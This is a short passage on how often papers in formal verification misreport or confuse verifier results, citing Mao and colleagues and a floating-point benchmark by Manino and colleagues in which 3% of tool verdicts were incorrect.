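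No survey or audit appears to have counted how often these confusions occur. Mao and colleagues say that papers "often" compare results obtained with different verifiers, but they don't give a number. Le and Cao cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues that targets floating-point errors, in which 3% of the verification tools' verdicts were incorrect. That rate doesn't include cases where a paper misreports a correct verdict.
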